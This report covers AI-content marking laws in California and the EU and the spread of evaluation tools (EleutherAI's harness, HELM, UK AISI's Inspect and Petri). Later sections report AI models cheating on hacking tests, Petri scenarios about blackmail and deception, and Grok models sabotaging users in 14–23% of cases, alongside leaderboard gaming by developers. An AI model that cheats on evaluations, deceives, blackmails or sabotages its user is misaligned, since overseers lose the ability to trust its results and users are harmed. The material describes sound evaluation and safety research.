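The two laws' penalties differ greatly in size. In California, a company that went a whole year without a checking tool would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day. The EU maximum, which Faegre Drinker (2026) sets out, would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. California's flat rate is a small expense for a very large company, but at $150,000 a month it could ruin a two-person project.

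### California's quick rewrite

California changed its law after eight weeks, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September. The bill took effect immediately. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the batch of AI bills that included it.

SB 1000 removed the threshold of a million monthly users. It also narrowed an exemption for entertainment products to video games only, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law now covers small phone apps like those that mostly left their images unmarked in the Maastricht study, if Californians can use them.

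The rewrite also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label, probably because the legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust (text of SB 1000, published by CalMatters, 2026). A lawsuit filed before the change can't continue if the conduct would be legal under the new version, which protects companies that failed to offer the visible label in August.

The "AI detection tool" in the original law became a "disclosure verification tool", a more accurate name because the tool only has to recognise the company's own output. A company may now send its users to somebody else's tool that can read the company's marks, and may limit access to prevent misuse. A company whose generator uses SynthID might be able to rely on Google's public website, if the site meets the law's other conditions, including a way for outside programs to run the check.

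### Platforms in 2027 and cameras in 2028

From 1 January 2027, California's law will also apply to large platforms, meaning social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. AB 2713, a second bill signed on 30 September, sets out their duties (CalMatters, 2026). Platforms must detect provenance data, show users whether it identifies something as AI-generated or as captured by a camera, and let users inspect it. As far as technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly stripping the data.

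This addresses one of the worst losses of credentials between a picture's maker and its viewer, since all eight platforms in The Washington Post's 2025 test removed them. But platforms only have to handle data that follows, or is compatible with, a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA manifests clearly qualify, and the older IPTC field that Meta uses probably does too. SynthID is Google's own technology, so platforms can probably ignore it. California's governor announced a ban on deleting "a digital watermark", but the ban in AB 2713 covers provenance data and digital signatures.

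Also from January, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host one that does not add the hidden mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues had suggested that Hugging Face adopt such a rule voluntarily.

Starting in 2028, the law will require makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California to have their devices embed provenance information by default. With most dedicated cameras that can sign pictures today, the owner chooses whether to sign them.

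### How the EU's code names the techniques

Article 50 requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't name a technique or make clear whether a line of ordinary metadata would be enough. The EU therefore commissioned a voluntary code of practice, which came out on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting from September 2025, with three rounds of consultation and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments.

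In the code, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) use "will" for measures that a signatory needs to comply with the law, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. The central required measure is two layers of marking on images, video, sound and document files. One layer is metadata with a digital signature and a timestamp, and the other is an imperceptible watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC concludes that no other technology fits the description of the first layer. In practice, the C2PA specification, which a few companies began writing in 2021, is now the easiest way to meet the metadata requirement.

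Text pasted into a message can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough there, and it is needed only for passages longer than 200 tokens. That is about the shortest length at which detection worked tolerably in OpenAI's tests. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that text watermarks may be less reliable, and let companies restrict the text detector to verified experts.

Signatories must also keep existing marks when a user feeds a marked picture into their system, and forbid users from deliberately removing marks. They must make free detection possible by publishing a specification that others can build on, releasing software, or running an online service.

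By 2 February 2027, the separate detectors have to work together. Companies can adopt a shared industry standard that sends each query to the right detector, or add a publicly readable signpost to the content to identify which detector to use. Either way, reporters would not have to try one company's site after another. A signpost is simpler to build, but it has to survive the same cropping and compression as the mark it points to.

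The code is weak on testing. A company may replace the two layers with another technique if it can show that the result is at least as good, but regulators do not yet have recognised benchmarks for judging this. Until they do, companies may rely on their own documented tests, subject to review by the authorities. The complaint that a company can install a weak watermark and call it compliance is therefore still reasonable, although regulators can now demand the test results.

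### What a signature brings

A company can comply with Article 50 without signing the code, but it will have to do more to show that it complies, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories can cite their adherence to the code as evidence of compliance, though not as conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must document why their own methods are adequate, may have to compare them with the code item by item, and may get more requests for information from regulators.

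A signatory has to accept every commitment in a section. Section 1 is for companies that make AI generators, and Section 2 is for organisations that publish AI content. Makers of underlying models and of marking tools may also sign Section 1, which can make compliance easier for companies that build apps on their work.

### California's part in the code

State Senator Josh Becker, who co-wrote California's law, told a television station that legislators had worked closely with the EU so that both laws could start on the same date. *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026) also quotes him as saying "This is now a global standard really because of my bill".

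He has some support from Europe. In a statement included in Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the three experts who led the work on Section 1 said California's act played an "instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the marking rules. But the EU adopted the AI Act, which requires marking, a few months before California's governor signed SB 942, so California influenced the details of the code rather than Europe's decision to require marks.

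The overlap between the two laws makes compliance cheaper, because a company can build one system of signed metadata and watermarks for both. In Europe, it would also need a text watermark, which California's law doesn't require.

### Who signed and who stayed out

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, and about half of them were small, young companies. By 18 November there were 266 signatories, 40% more, according to European Commission figures. Of these, 103 had signed Section 1 and 219 Section 2, so 56 must have signed both.

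The Section 1 list is the one to watch, because its members control the generators. It includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Black Forest Labs, whose image models many other companies use. Several large names were still missing in November:

- Adobe, Midjourney, Runway and Stability AI, which make image or video generators
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate speech and music
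- HeyGen, which makes talking avatars
- Amazon, Apple, TikTok and Elon Musk's xAI

No leading Chinese model developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, appeared either.

Some companies that aren't on the list still mark their content. Adobe's Firefly signs its images automatically, and Apple and ElevenLabs have both adopted SynthID. Signing the code is most useful to a company that has already built most of what the code requires, since it gets the legal benefit for little extra work.

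### A census of detectors

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company offers a detector than whether it keeps a promise. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose services appeared to exceed California's original threshold of a million monthly users, based on web traffic estimates. The companies were Adobe, ElevenLabs, Google, HeyGen, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Suno, Synthesia, TikTok and xAI. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

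Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Indicator and WITNESS ran 243 tests and found that only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified every image from its own generator.

These are poor results, since a company that chose the mark and holds the key has a much easier job than someone guessing whether an unknown picture is fake. But "every image" is a strict standard, and a detector that missed one picture in 50 would fail it just like one that missed half.

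Indicator described the seven missing detectors as an apparent violation of current law. That is fair for California, whose law had no transition period, but the EU had given existing systems until December. Web traffic is also an imperfect guide to who was covered. Nearly everyone who visits TikTok comes to watch videos, so its total traffic doesn't show how many people use its AI tools. SB 1000 has since abolished the user threshold, so the number of users no longer determines who is covered.

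Six of the 13 companies were on the Section 1 list in November. The seven non-signatories aren't necessarily the seven that lacked a detector. Mistral, for instance, signed but seems to have opened its public checking page only in December. According to Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Meta had a research demo of a detector for its own images by the time it signed.

### After the December deadline

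Neither California nor the EU seems to have announced a penalty under its marking law by early December 2026. The lack of penalties means little in the EU, where existing systems became subject to the duty only on 2 December. It is harder to explain in California, where the attorney general has been able to sue since August. A prosecutor might reasonably have waited for the rewrite of the law, but that has been in force since the end of September. Nobody seems to have repeated the detector census by early December either.

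Several companies have changed their products even though nobody has yet paid a fine. The most visible examples are the three that released text watermarks to comply with the EU law. As a result, some tools that had only been announced or made available are now on by default. The laws have done less to get people to rely on the marks, because recipients of a marked file don't have to check it. The only exception is California's requirement for large platforms, which starts in January.

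A second census in early 2027 would be more informative than the first, because both laws will cover nearly every generator by then, and the EU signatories' detectors are supposed to work together.

### Marking duties elsewhere

Three other US states had passed provenance laws by June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026). Utah's law resembles California's but protects companies that adopt reasonable safeguards. Washington's takes effect in February 2027, and Connecticut's requires companies to preserve provenance data. Arizona and Ohio were considering bills. The United States has no federal standard for marking AI content. Bloomberg Law warned that the Trump administration, which opposes most state regulation of AI, could challenge California's law in court.

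China's labeling rules took effect in September 2025, before California's or the EU's. They require AI services to put a visible label on content that could mislead the public and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users what they find. If it is missing but the platform's own software finds signs of AI, the platform must label the item as suspected AI content. This second check can catch files that have lost their metadata, which California's platform rules cannot do, but it can also produce mistaken labels like those that have angered creators elsewhere.

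### Objections to compulsory marking

Both laws centre on marks that people cannot see. California has dropped its visible option, and the EU's duty to label deepfakes applies only to "deployers", which excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Neither law requires someone who posts a fake video of a neighbour from a private account to label it.

Supporters can answer that a platform can turn a hidden mark into a visible notice in any language, whereas a caption on the picture disappears when someone crops it out. That works only if platforms show the notice, and they have been reluctant. When Meta signed the EU code, Reinisch, its head of public policy in Europe, warned against a growing array of labels that overwhelm people. Meta would have to display many of those labels, but the problem is real, because people would soon learn to ignore notices if every picture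 with an AI-brightened sky carried one.

Lawyers at Crowell & Moring also warned in 2025 that detection tools could create a false sense of security, which more sophisticated deceivers would exploit. Linking the detectors should reduce the risk that someone trusts a fake after checking it with the wrong company's tool, but it won't help with generators that leave no mark. Becker himself accepts that people will have to remain sceptical online.

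Marks can also stigmatise legitimate uses of AI, and both laws make some allowance for this. The EU exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and California's law doesn't cover minor changes such as cropping, sharpening and removing background noise. Under SB 1000, the hidden mark must also record whether the system created or altered the content, which could help platforms avoid repeating Meta's mistake of labelling real photographs "Made with AI".

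Someone who has lost the ability to speak may use an AI voice for every conversation, and has good reason not to want every recording marked as synthetic. California has exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. Companies that falsely claim the exemption face a penalty of $50,000 a day. Once the exemption ends, the mark must indicate whether the system is assistive technology. This would distinguish the speaker from a fraudster, but it could also reveal a disability to anyone who checks the file.

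The burden on small and open-source developers has grown since the law began. A student who puts an image generator online for Californians to try must now offer a free checking tool that accepts uploads or links and works with other programs, and must collect feedback on how well it performs. The original law also required companies to revoke the licence of anyone who disabled the marks, which has almost no effect once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model. SB 1000 replaced this requirement. A developer who knows that an identifiable licensee has broken the rules now has 72 hours to either end the licence or send a notice, and does not have to look for violations.

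The marking itself need not cost much, since developers can use the free watermarking library that several generators in the Maastricht study already used. The EU code allows small companies simpler ways to comply and lets them use marks that a model's developer has built in. California lets developers use a third party's checking tool, which should help most, provided someone runs one that reads the free library's marks and meets the law's conditions. Otherwise, the student has to build and maintain a public checking tool for a model that may have only a few dozen users.

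## The EleutherAI evaluation harness

The Language Model Evaluation Harness became a common tool for testing open models, which anyone can download and run, though no law required its use. EleutherAI started the program in August 2020, the same year it formed as a group of volunteers who wanted to build such models.

In 2020, OpenAI described most of its methods for testing GPT-3 but released no code, as the harness's maintainers explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). Before the harness, anyone who wanted to compare a new model with GPT-3 had to rebuild each test from the description.

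### How the harness runs a test

A test in the harness is called a task, and is usually a short configuration file. The file specifies a set of questions, the wording of the prompt (the text sent to the model), the type of request, and the rules for turning the result into a score. The code that connects to each model is separate, so a hundred tasks and fifty models need 150 pieces of code instead of the 5,000 needed if every pairing had its own program.

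The harness can have a model generate text, compute how likely the model is to produce a given text, or compute perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a long document. Generated text is the hardest to score, because a correct answer can take many forms. Biderman and colleagues note that the best tools for recognising when two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested.

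Multiple-choice questions avoid that difficulty, but there are several ways to score them. One question in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell, and the correct answer is A. The table gives invented probabilities for what a model might write after the word "Answer:".

| Answer | Letter alone | Letter and full text | Length in tokens | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
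| A. via protein transporters called GLUT4 | 20% | 0.2% | 10 | 54% |
| B. only in the presence of insulin | 15% | 0.3% | 7 | 44% |
| C. via hexokinase | 5% | 0.5% | 6 | 41% |
| D. via monocarboxylic acid transporters | 5% | 0.005% | 9 | 33% |

If the program compares only the four letters, A scores highest and the model gets the point, but if it compares the full answers, C scores highest and the model gets nothing. Long answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. Taking the geometric mean over the tokens corrects for length, and A scores highest again.

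Suppose also that the model's most likely next word was "Glucose", at 30%, rather than a letter. A program that lets the model write its answer would then get "Glucose", find no A, and mark the question wrong, even though the model and the question are the same as in the other cases.

### One model, two MMLU scores

In 2023 this problem puzzled users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models that Hugging Face ran with the harness. Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three versions of the test. The original code, from MMLU's creators, compared answer letters, Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) checked generated text, and the EleutherAI harness compared full answers.

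| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Compared with the other two methods, the harness gave the strongest models lower scores and some of the weakest models higher scores. It ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, which led by about seven points under the other methods. The scoring rule may not account for the whole gap, because the prompts also differed slightly. For instance, the harness left out a line naming the subject.

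Because anyone could read the harness's code and propose a change, a contributor was able to rewrite its version of MMLU to match the original. Hugging Face then began running all the models again.

However, no format suits every model. Biderman and colleagues tested several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, first by comparing the likelihoods of the answer texts and then by listing the options with letters. Switching to the second format raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%. For chat models, RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* says the usual method now is to have the model write the letter, with no worked examples in the prompt.

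### Why researchers took it up

The harness saved its first user a lot of work. Even one test can take many hours to implement properly, and a typical model release reports scores on dozens. Small choices, such as averaging MMLU over all questions rather than over its 57 subjects, can change the result by several points. A small team could install the harness instead of making all of these decisions itself.

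A researcher with a downloaded model can run the harness alone, so adopting it required no one else's agreement. The people who did the work also benefited from it, as with the successful internet standards that Thaler and Aboba reviewed.

The maintainers also avoided arguments about what to measure by accepting tasks from outsiders and letting users choose which tests to run. When deciding how to run each test, they first look for a method that most model developers agree on, and they use it even if it differs from the benchmark's official code. Biderman and colleagues explain that developers are harder to influence than people who only evaluate models, and that most users will copy the developers anyway. Following the developers probably helped the harness spread, but it also gives these companies a lot of influence over how everyone tests their models.

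### How many people use it

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 12,200 stars on GitHub | April 2026 | Accounts that have bookmarked the project |
| "Hundreds of papers" | Undated | The maintainers' estimate of research papers using it |
| "Dozens of organizations" | Undated | Internal users, according to the maintainers |
| Over 11,000 models | From 2023 | Models tested for the Open LLM Leaderboard |

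The star count comes from Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* and shows interest rather than use. The two estimates come from the package page, EleutherAI's *lm-eval*, which lists NVIDIA and Cohere among the organisations. The page describes the leaderboard as still running, so the estimates probably date from before it closed in March 2025. The number of models comes from Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*. It is the most reliable of the four figures, although one person could submit many variants of the same model.

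The project is still active. The latest version on the package index came out in May 2026 and is still classed as "Alpha", a label for early, unfinished software (EleutherAI, *lm-eval 0.4.12*, 2026). *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors to that version, including people at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Mistral and a South Korean securities firm. An affiliation doesn't prove that an employer uses the harness, but such a mixed list is better evidence of wide uptake than the number of stars.

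### HELM's curated alternative

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models took the opposite approach with HELM. Its researchers chose the scenarios and metrics, including bias and toxicity as well as accuracy, and published the results, so readers could compare many models without running the tests themselves.

Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized companies for reporting MMLU scores obtained with non-standard prompting, and cited a Google post about Gemini Ultra. HELM used the same simple prompts for every model and published every raw prompt and answer.

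Researchers have used HELM mostly as a source of published results. It seems to have been less popular for running everyday tests, and Hugging Face chose EleutherAI's harness for its leaderboard, although it praised both. A developer testing an unfinished model, perhaps on a task HELM doesn't cover, has more use for an adaptable tool than for a fixed set of comparisons.

HELM's openness has helped people check its work. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 of its tests and compared the answers one by one with Stanford's. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, roughly what random variation in the models' output would produce. On another test, the same recipe had selected different questions because a change in other software had reordered the data. On a third, the official record for the Pythia models contained only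 empty answers, all scored zero, whereas the rerun produced real answers and low but non-zero scores.

### What the leaderboard did to the scores

The Open LLM Leaderboard did more than anything else to get people to rely on the harness. The leaderboard started as an internal tool for a Hugging Face team that could not reproduce other developers' published scores, and became a place where people looked for models to try. By mid-2024 it had attracted more than 2 million visitors in ten months, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*.

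A high rank was now valuable, and some developers pursued it directly. Biderman and colleagues report that people trained models to match the leaderboard's format, down to the separator characters in a particular version of the harness, rather than to improve the abilities being tested. Some training sets also included questions from two of the tests, GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA, so a model trained on them could score well by remembering the answers. This may have been accidental, since developers often combine public datasets without checking everything in them.

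In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests with six harder ones. It also worked with EleutherAI to fix faults in the harness. One rule had cut off answers to GSM8K at the first colon, so some capable but wordy models scored zero.

The new version also had a scoring fault. The program rejected some correct answers to its hard mathematics test because of their formatting, so Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025. The average on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking, according to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*.

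The leaderboard closed the following month. In a Hugging Face post, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several specialised leaderboards instead, arguing that sharing the work was more sustainable than having one company evaluate every model. burtenshaw gave no fuller reason, but the effort of maintaining the leaderboard very likely contributed, since Hugging Face ran the tests on spare computing time and would have had to keep replacing them as models improved.

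One user replied that hobbyists had lost the only place where they could compare their own models with everyone else's. The complaint was fair, and the first replacement on the list, Chatbot Arena, was also flawed. It ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers, which makes it hard to train on a fixed set of questions. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company had tested 27 private variants there before releasing a model that ranked second. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the best score among them would have overstated their quality.

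### A measure of capability

The harness spread as a way to measure what models can do, and very little safety testing spread with it. The leaderboard's first set of tests covered general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics. The test closest to safety was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The 2024 version of the leaderboard dropped TruthfulQA, and none of its six new tests measured safety.

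Contributors have added several safety tests to the harness, including ones for toxic language and for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. But users choose which tests to run, and a developer trying to climb a ranking had no reason to run tests that didn't count toward it.

Tests of this kind may also be poor predictors of how models behave in practice. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which models that appeared less biased on standard tests still amplified biases in realistic settings such as medicine. A harness built mainly to score one answer at a time is also poorly suited to testing AI agents, which take many steps and use other software. The UK government's Inspect was designed to test agents.

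Shared software has still helped safety indirectly, because it lets outsiders test a model without relying on its developer's claims. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 public results from many harnesses, papers and leaderboards. Only 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks came solely from the model's developer, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks.

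### Frontier developers' own code

Frontier developers seem to produce most of their published scores with their own code. OpenAI has released some of its code as a separate package, simple-evals, and Meta adapted MMLU's original program for LLaMA. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that a company's test code may depend on internal systems it can't easily publish, but they describe the result as a norm in which developers "grade their own homework".

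Outsiders can't always repeat that work with the harness. Many companies sell access to their models without revealing the probabilities the models assign to each word, which rules out scoring by letter or by full answer. Running many tests through a paid service is also expensive, and independent researchers have less money than the developers do.

Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. They checked the records for basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' included none. Some of the missing settings may be in company PDFs that nobody has copied into the database, but a researcher comparing the scores still has to look for them.

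### A common format for results

The EvalEval Coalition, which Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host, launched a shared format for evaluation results called Every Eval Ever in February 2026. Each record lists who ran a test, on which model, with what settings, and what the score means. Contributors can automatically convert results from the EleutherAI harness, HELM and Inspect, so they don't have to switch tools. By May the collection had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models.

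Batzner and colleagues use two perplexity scores for Llama-2-7B to show why the extra detail matters. One widely used script gives 5.47 and the EleutherAI harness gives 8.79, where lower is better. The model's predictions were identical, but the script averages over tokens and the harness averages over words. A table that labeled both scores only "perplexity" would make them look like results from two different models.

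In February 2026, Hugging Face also introduced Community Evals, which lets the owners of a benchmark host their own leaderboard of scores collected from model pages across the site. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the owners define the test in a file based on Inspect's format, not EleutherAI's.

A shared format is harder to get adopted than the harness was, because the person who fills in the settings does the work while most of the benefit goes to whoever later compares the results. Batzner and colleagues call evaluation infrastructure a public good that no single organisation has enough incentive to build. Their converters reduce the work to almost nothing when the original program saved its settings, but many results come from papers and web pages that omit them. On average, only 23% of records included the temperature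 when each of the 31 kinds of source was weighted equally. Researchers have already used the collection to study how quickly benchmarks become too easy for models, so it has reached the relied-on level in a small way. It can't make frontier developers' scores comparable until those companies supply the missing settings.

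## Inspect: a government's evaluation framework

In June 2023, the UK's technology department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, the government's new AI Safety Institute (UK AISI, now the AI Security Institute) had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its progress report. That month, the institute released Inspect, the software it used to test frontier models, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code for free.

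J.J. Allaire, who had earlier worked on RStudio, a popular program for statisticians, led the project. Allaire (2024) explained in *Case Study* that AISI chose an open licence to build trust and encourage wide participation. The aim was to give governments, researchers and AI companies software they could all use.

### One test, from dataset to log

Capture the flag is a common computer security exercise in which a player searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text. UK AISI's *Inspect*, the program's documentation, includes a version for teaching newcomers in which an AI model is the player.

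The test starts with a dataset. Each entry, or sample, contains an instruction for the model, the files to put on a practice computer, and the correct flag.

The solver is the part of the test that turns the instruction into an answer. For a trivia question, it can be a single request to the model. For capture the flag, it is an agent, meaning a loop in which the model generates reasoning about the problem, outputs an action to run, receives the result and repeats.

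Suppose the flag is in a locked archive and the password is in a saved email. The model can only write text, so it requests a command to list the files. Inspect runs the command with a command-line tool and sends back the list. The model then asks to search the emails, finds the password, opens the archive and submits the flag. All the commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the model's code away from the researcher's computer.

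The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the right flag. In this example, the model gets three attempts and the run ends after 30 messages. Other tests need more judgement, such as deciding whether a piece of security advice is correct, and Inspect can have a model grade those answers. Unless the researcher names a different grader, the model being tested grades its own answers, which is a risky default.

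Finally, Inspect saves a log of the messages, commands and results. A researcher can use the log to tell whether a model failed to find the password or had a broken command line. The log can also reveal whether a model solved the problem or cheated, which a score alone can't show. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

A question-and-answer harness like EleutherAI's needs little of this machinery, because the model usually answers once and stops. An agent may take many steps, and its score depends on how many the researcher allows. If a model needs 40 messages to find the flag, it will always fail under a limit of 30. AISI has found that raising the limits on computing power in agent tests changes how capable models appear. Two organisations that want comparable results therefore need to share their settings as well as their questions.

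Inspect can also run commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, so researchers can test the products people use as well as the models inside them.

### Two testing organisations give up their own tools

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing frontier agents, had already built its own framework and run tens of thousands of samples with it. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organisation explains why it abandoned that framework after a three-month trial.

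Apollo had good reasons to keep its own framework. Moving its old tests to Inspect could take weeks and would introduce new bugs. A framework built for everyone would be more complicated than one written for a single team, and Apollo would lose control over the design and might wait longer for new features.

On the other hand, sharing tests with partners had meant painfully rewriting them for whichever framework the partner used. Apollo also wanted features such as secure sandboxes, which would have taken it months to build. But the Inspect team seems to have impressed Apollo most. The team often gave good answers to complex questions within minutes or hours, and it added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo came to trust that the team would maintain the software for at least a few years.

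AISI later quoted Apollo's phrase "features which would take us months to build ourselves" as a reason for the switch. But Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to gain, so its decision rested as much on confidence in the team as on the existing program.

METR, a non-profit that also tests frontier models, had its own tool, Vivaria. METR's *Comparison with Inspect* (2024) shows that Vivaria was ahead in several ways that August. Its users could limit an agent's time and spending, approve each action beforehand, or return to an earlier point in a run and retry with different settings. Inspect was better for ordinary question-and-answer tests, and its users could send a log to anyone, whereas Vivaria's users had to be on the same server to share one.

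Inspect has since gained spending limits and a way to approve actions. METR announces in *Vivaria* that it is moving to Inspect, winding down new work on its own tool, and recommending Inspect for new projects. By June 2026, METR had built a cloud testing platform on top of Inspect, which one of its technical staff called "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

### What governments and frontier developers use

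The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect. An AISI engineer wrote that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals. Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that AISI hired to maintain the collection, published his statement. AISI says other government institutions have also adopted Inspect, but doesn't name them.

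Among frontier developers, xAI has made the most direct public statement, and Anthropic uses a tool built on Inspect.

| Organisation | What it uses | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Inspect, for all new tests | Apollo Research |
| METR | Inspect, as the base of its testing platform | METR |
| CAISI | Inspect Evals, including as the basis for its Cybench test | Arcadia Impact and an AISI engineer |
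| xAI | Inspect, for Cybench on Grok 4 | xAI |
| Anthropic | Petri, an auditing tool based on Inspect | Anthropic for its use of Petri; The Decoder for the link to Inspect |

xAI used Inspect to run Cybench's 40 challenges on Grok 4, which solved 43% of them without hints, according to the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 53% for the newer model but doesn't name the software used. Readers therefore can't tell whether a change in the setup accounts for some of the ten-point gain.

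In November 2024, UK AISI counted frontier labs among Inspect's contributors, again without naming them. But a lab might contribute code so that Inspect can connect to its models, without using Inspect in its own safety tests. The public evidence supports the claim that some labs use Inspect or tools built on it, but not that Inspect is the labs' standard software.

Inspect has most clearly reached the relied-on level at AISI itself, which uses it for many of its tests of frontier models. AISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

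### Contributors, downloads and ready-made tests

Inspect grew from just over 50 contributors in November 2024 to more than 240 in June 2026. It had about 1.94 million downloads in one month, according to an undated count by the software index Ecosyste.ms, though many of those may have been automated.

A few people make most of the contributions to Inspect. Ecosyste.ms lists 1,316 contributions from 15 accounts. Two accounts in Allaire's name made half of them, and one other account made a quarter. Outsiders have also made improvements. A developer with a grant through the funding site Manifund had 56 changes accepted across Inspect and related packages in seven months, including support for one of Google's agents.

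AISI advertises more than 200 ready-made tests. In May 2026, Inspect Evals' *About the Register* put the collection at over 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks, since one evaluation can include several variants. The larger catalogue in UK AISI's *Evals* also includes tests from other collections. It offers a wide choice but has fewer distinct tests than entries, because it lists some tests more than once. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, appears twice, and FeatureBench, another programming test, has four entries.

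### Petri, a tool that changed hands

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to look for bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. The Decoder reported that it was based on Inspect. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as one in which a model might blackmail someone to protect its goals. An AI "auditor" then fills in the details, perhaps a fictional company with emails and software tools, and plays out the scene with the model being tested. A third model, the "judge", scores each conversation, and researchers read the most worrying ones themselves.

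In its pilot, Anthropic ran 111 of these scenarios on 14 models. Its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic called the results very provisional, but a rival could still reasonably doubt a ranking in which the toolmaker's model came first.

Anthropic later gave control of Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that Allaire founded, so that people across the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research, and AISI's red team, which looks for weaknesses in models and safeguards, now helps develop the tool, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

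xAI has also built an internal auditing tool from Petri's second version. It published the results for Grok 4.20, including how often the model worked against its user in the sabotage scenarios: 14% of the time, compared with 23% for Grok 4. Because xAI wrote its own scenarios and changed the tool, these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's. Even so, a commercial rival of Anthropic's found Petri useful enough to build on.

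### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect alone is not enough to run hundreds of agents safely. An organisation also needs isolated machines, a way to control spending on commercial models, and computers large enough to run the biggest open models. AISI published its methods for this in June 2026 as the Engineering Playbook. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* divides the work into five layers:

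- Evaluate, which covers writing and running tests
- Isolate, which matches the sandbox to the danger of the test
- Connect, which records and limits calls to outside models
- Run, which gives researchers their machines and data
- Scale, which provides supercomputer-sized capacity for large open models

AISI presents the playbook as a way for other organisations to build "their own AISI", and links to whatever code it has released. The playbook would save a new government institute much of the design work, but the institute would still have to pay for computers and hire people who can run them.

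### What it costs to keep tests working

AISI, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute created Inspect Evals, which grew from a few examples into a large library. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how volunteers worked in five-week groups to convert published tests to Inspect's format. The maintainers ran a frontier model on part of each new test and investigated when its score differed from the original by more than 5%. Differences were fairly common, because the original researchers often hadn't published their exact settings. To save money, volunteers often checked only a random sample of questions that cost at most $100 to run or made up 10–20% of the test.

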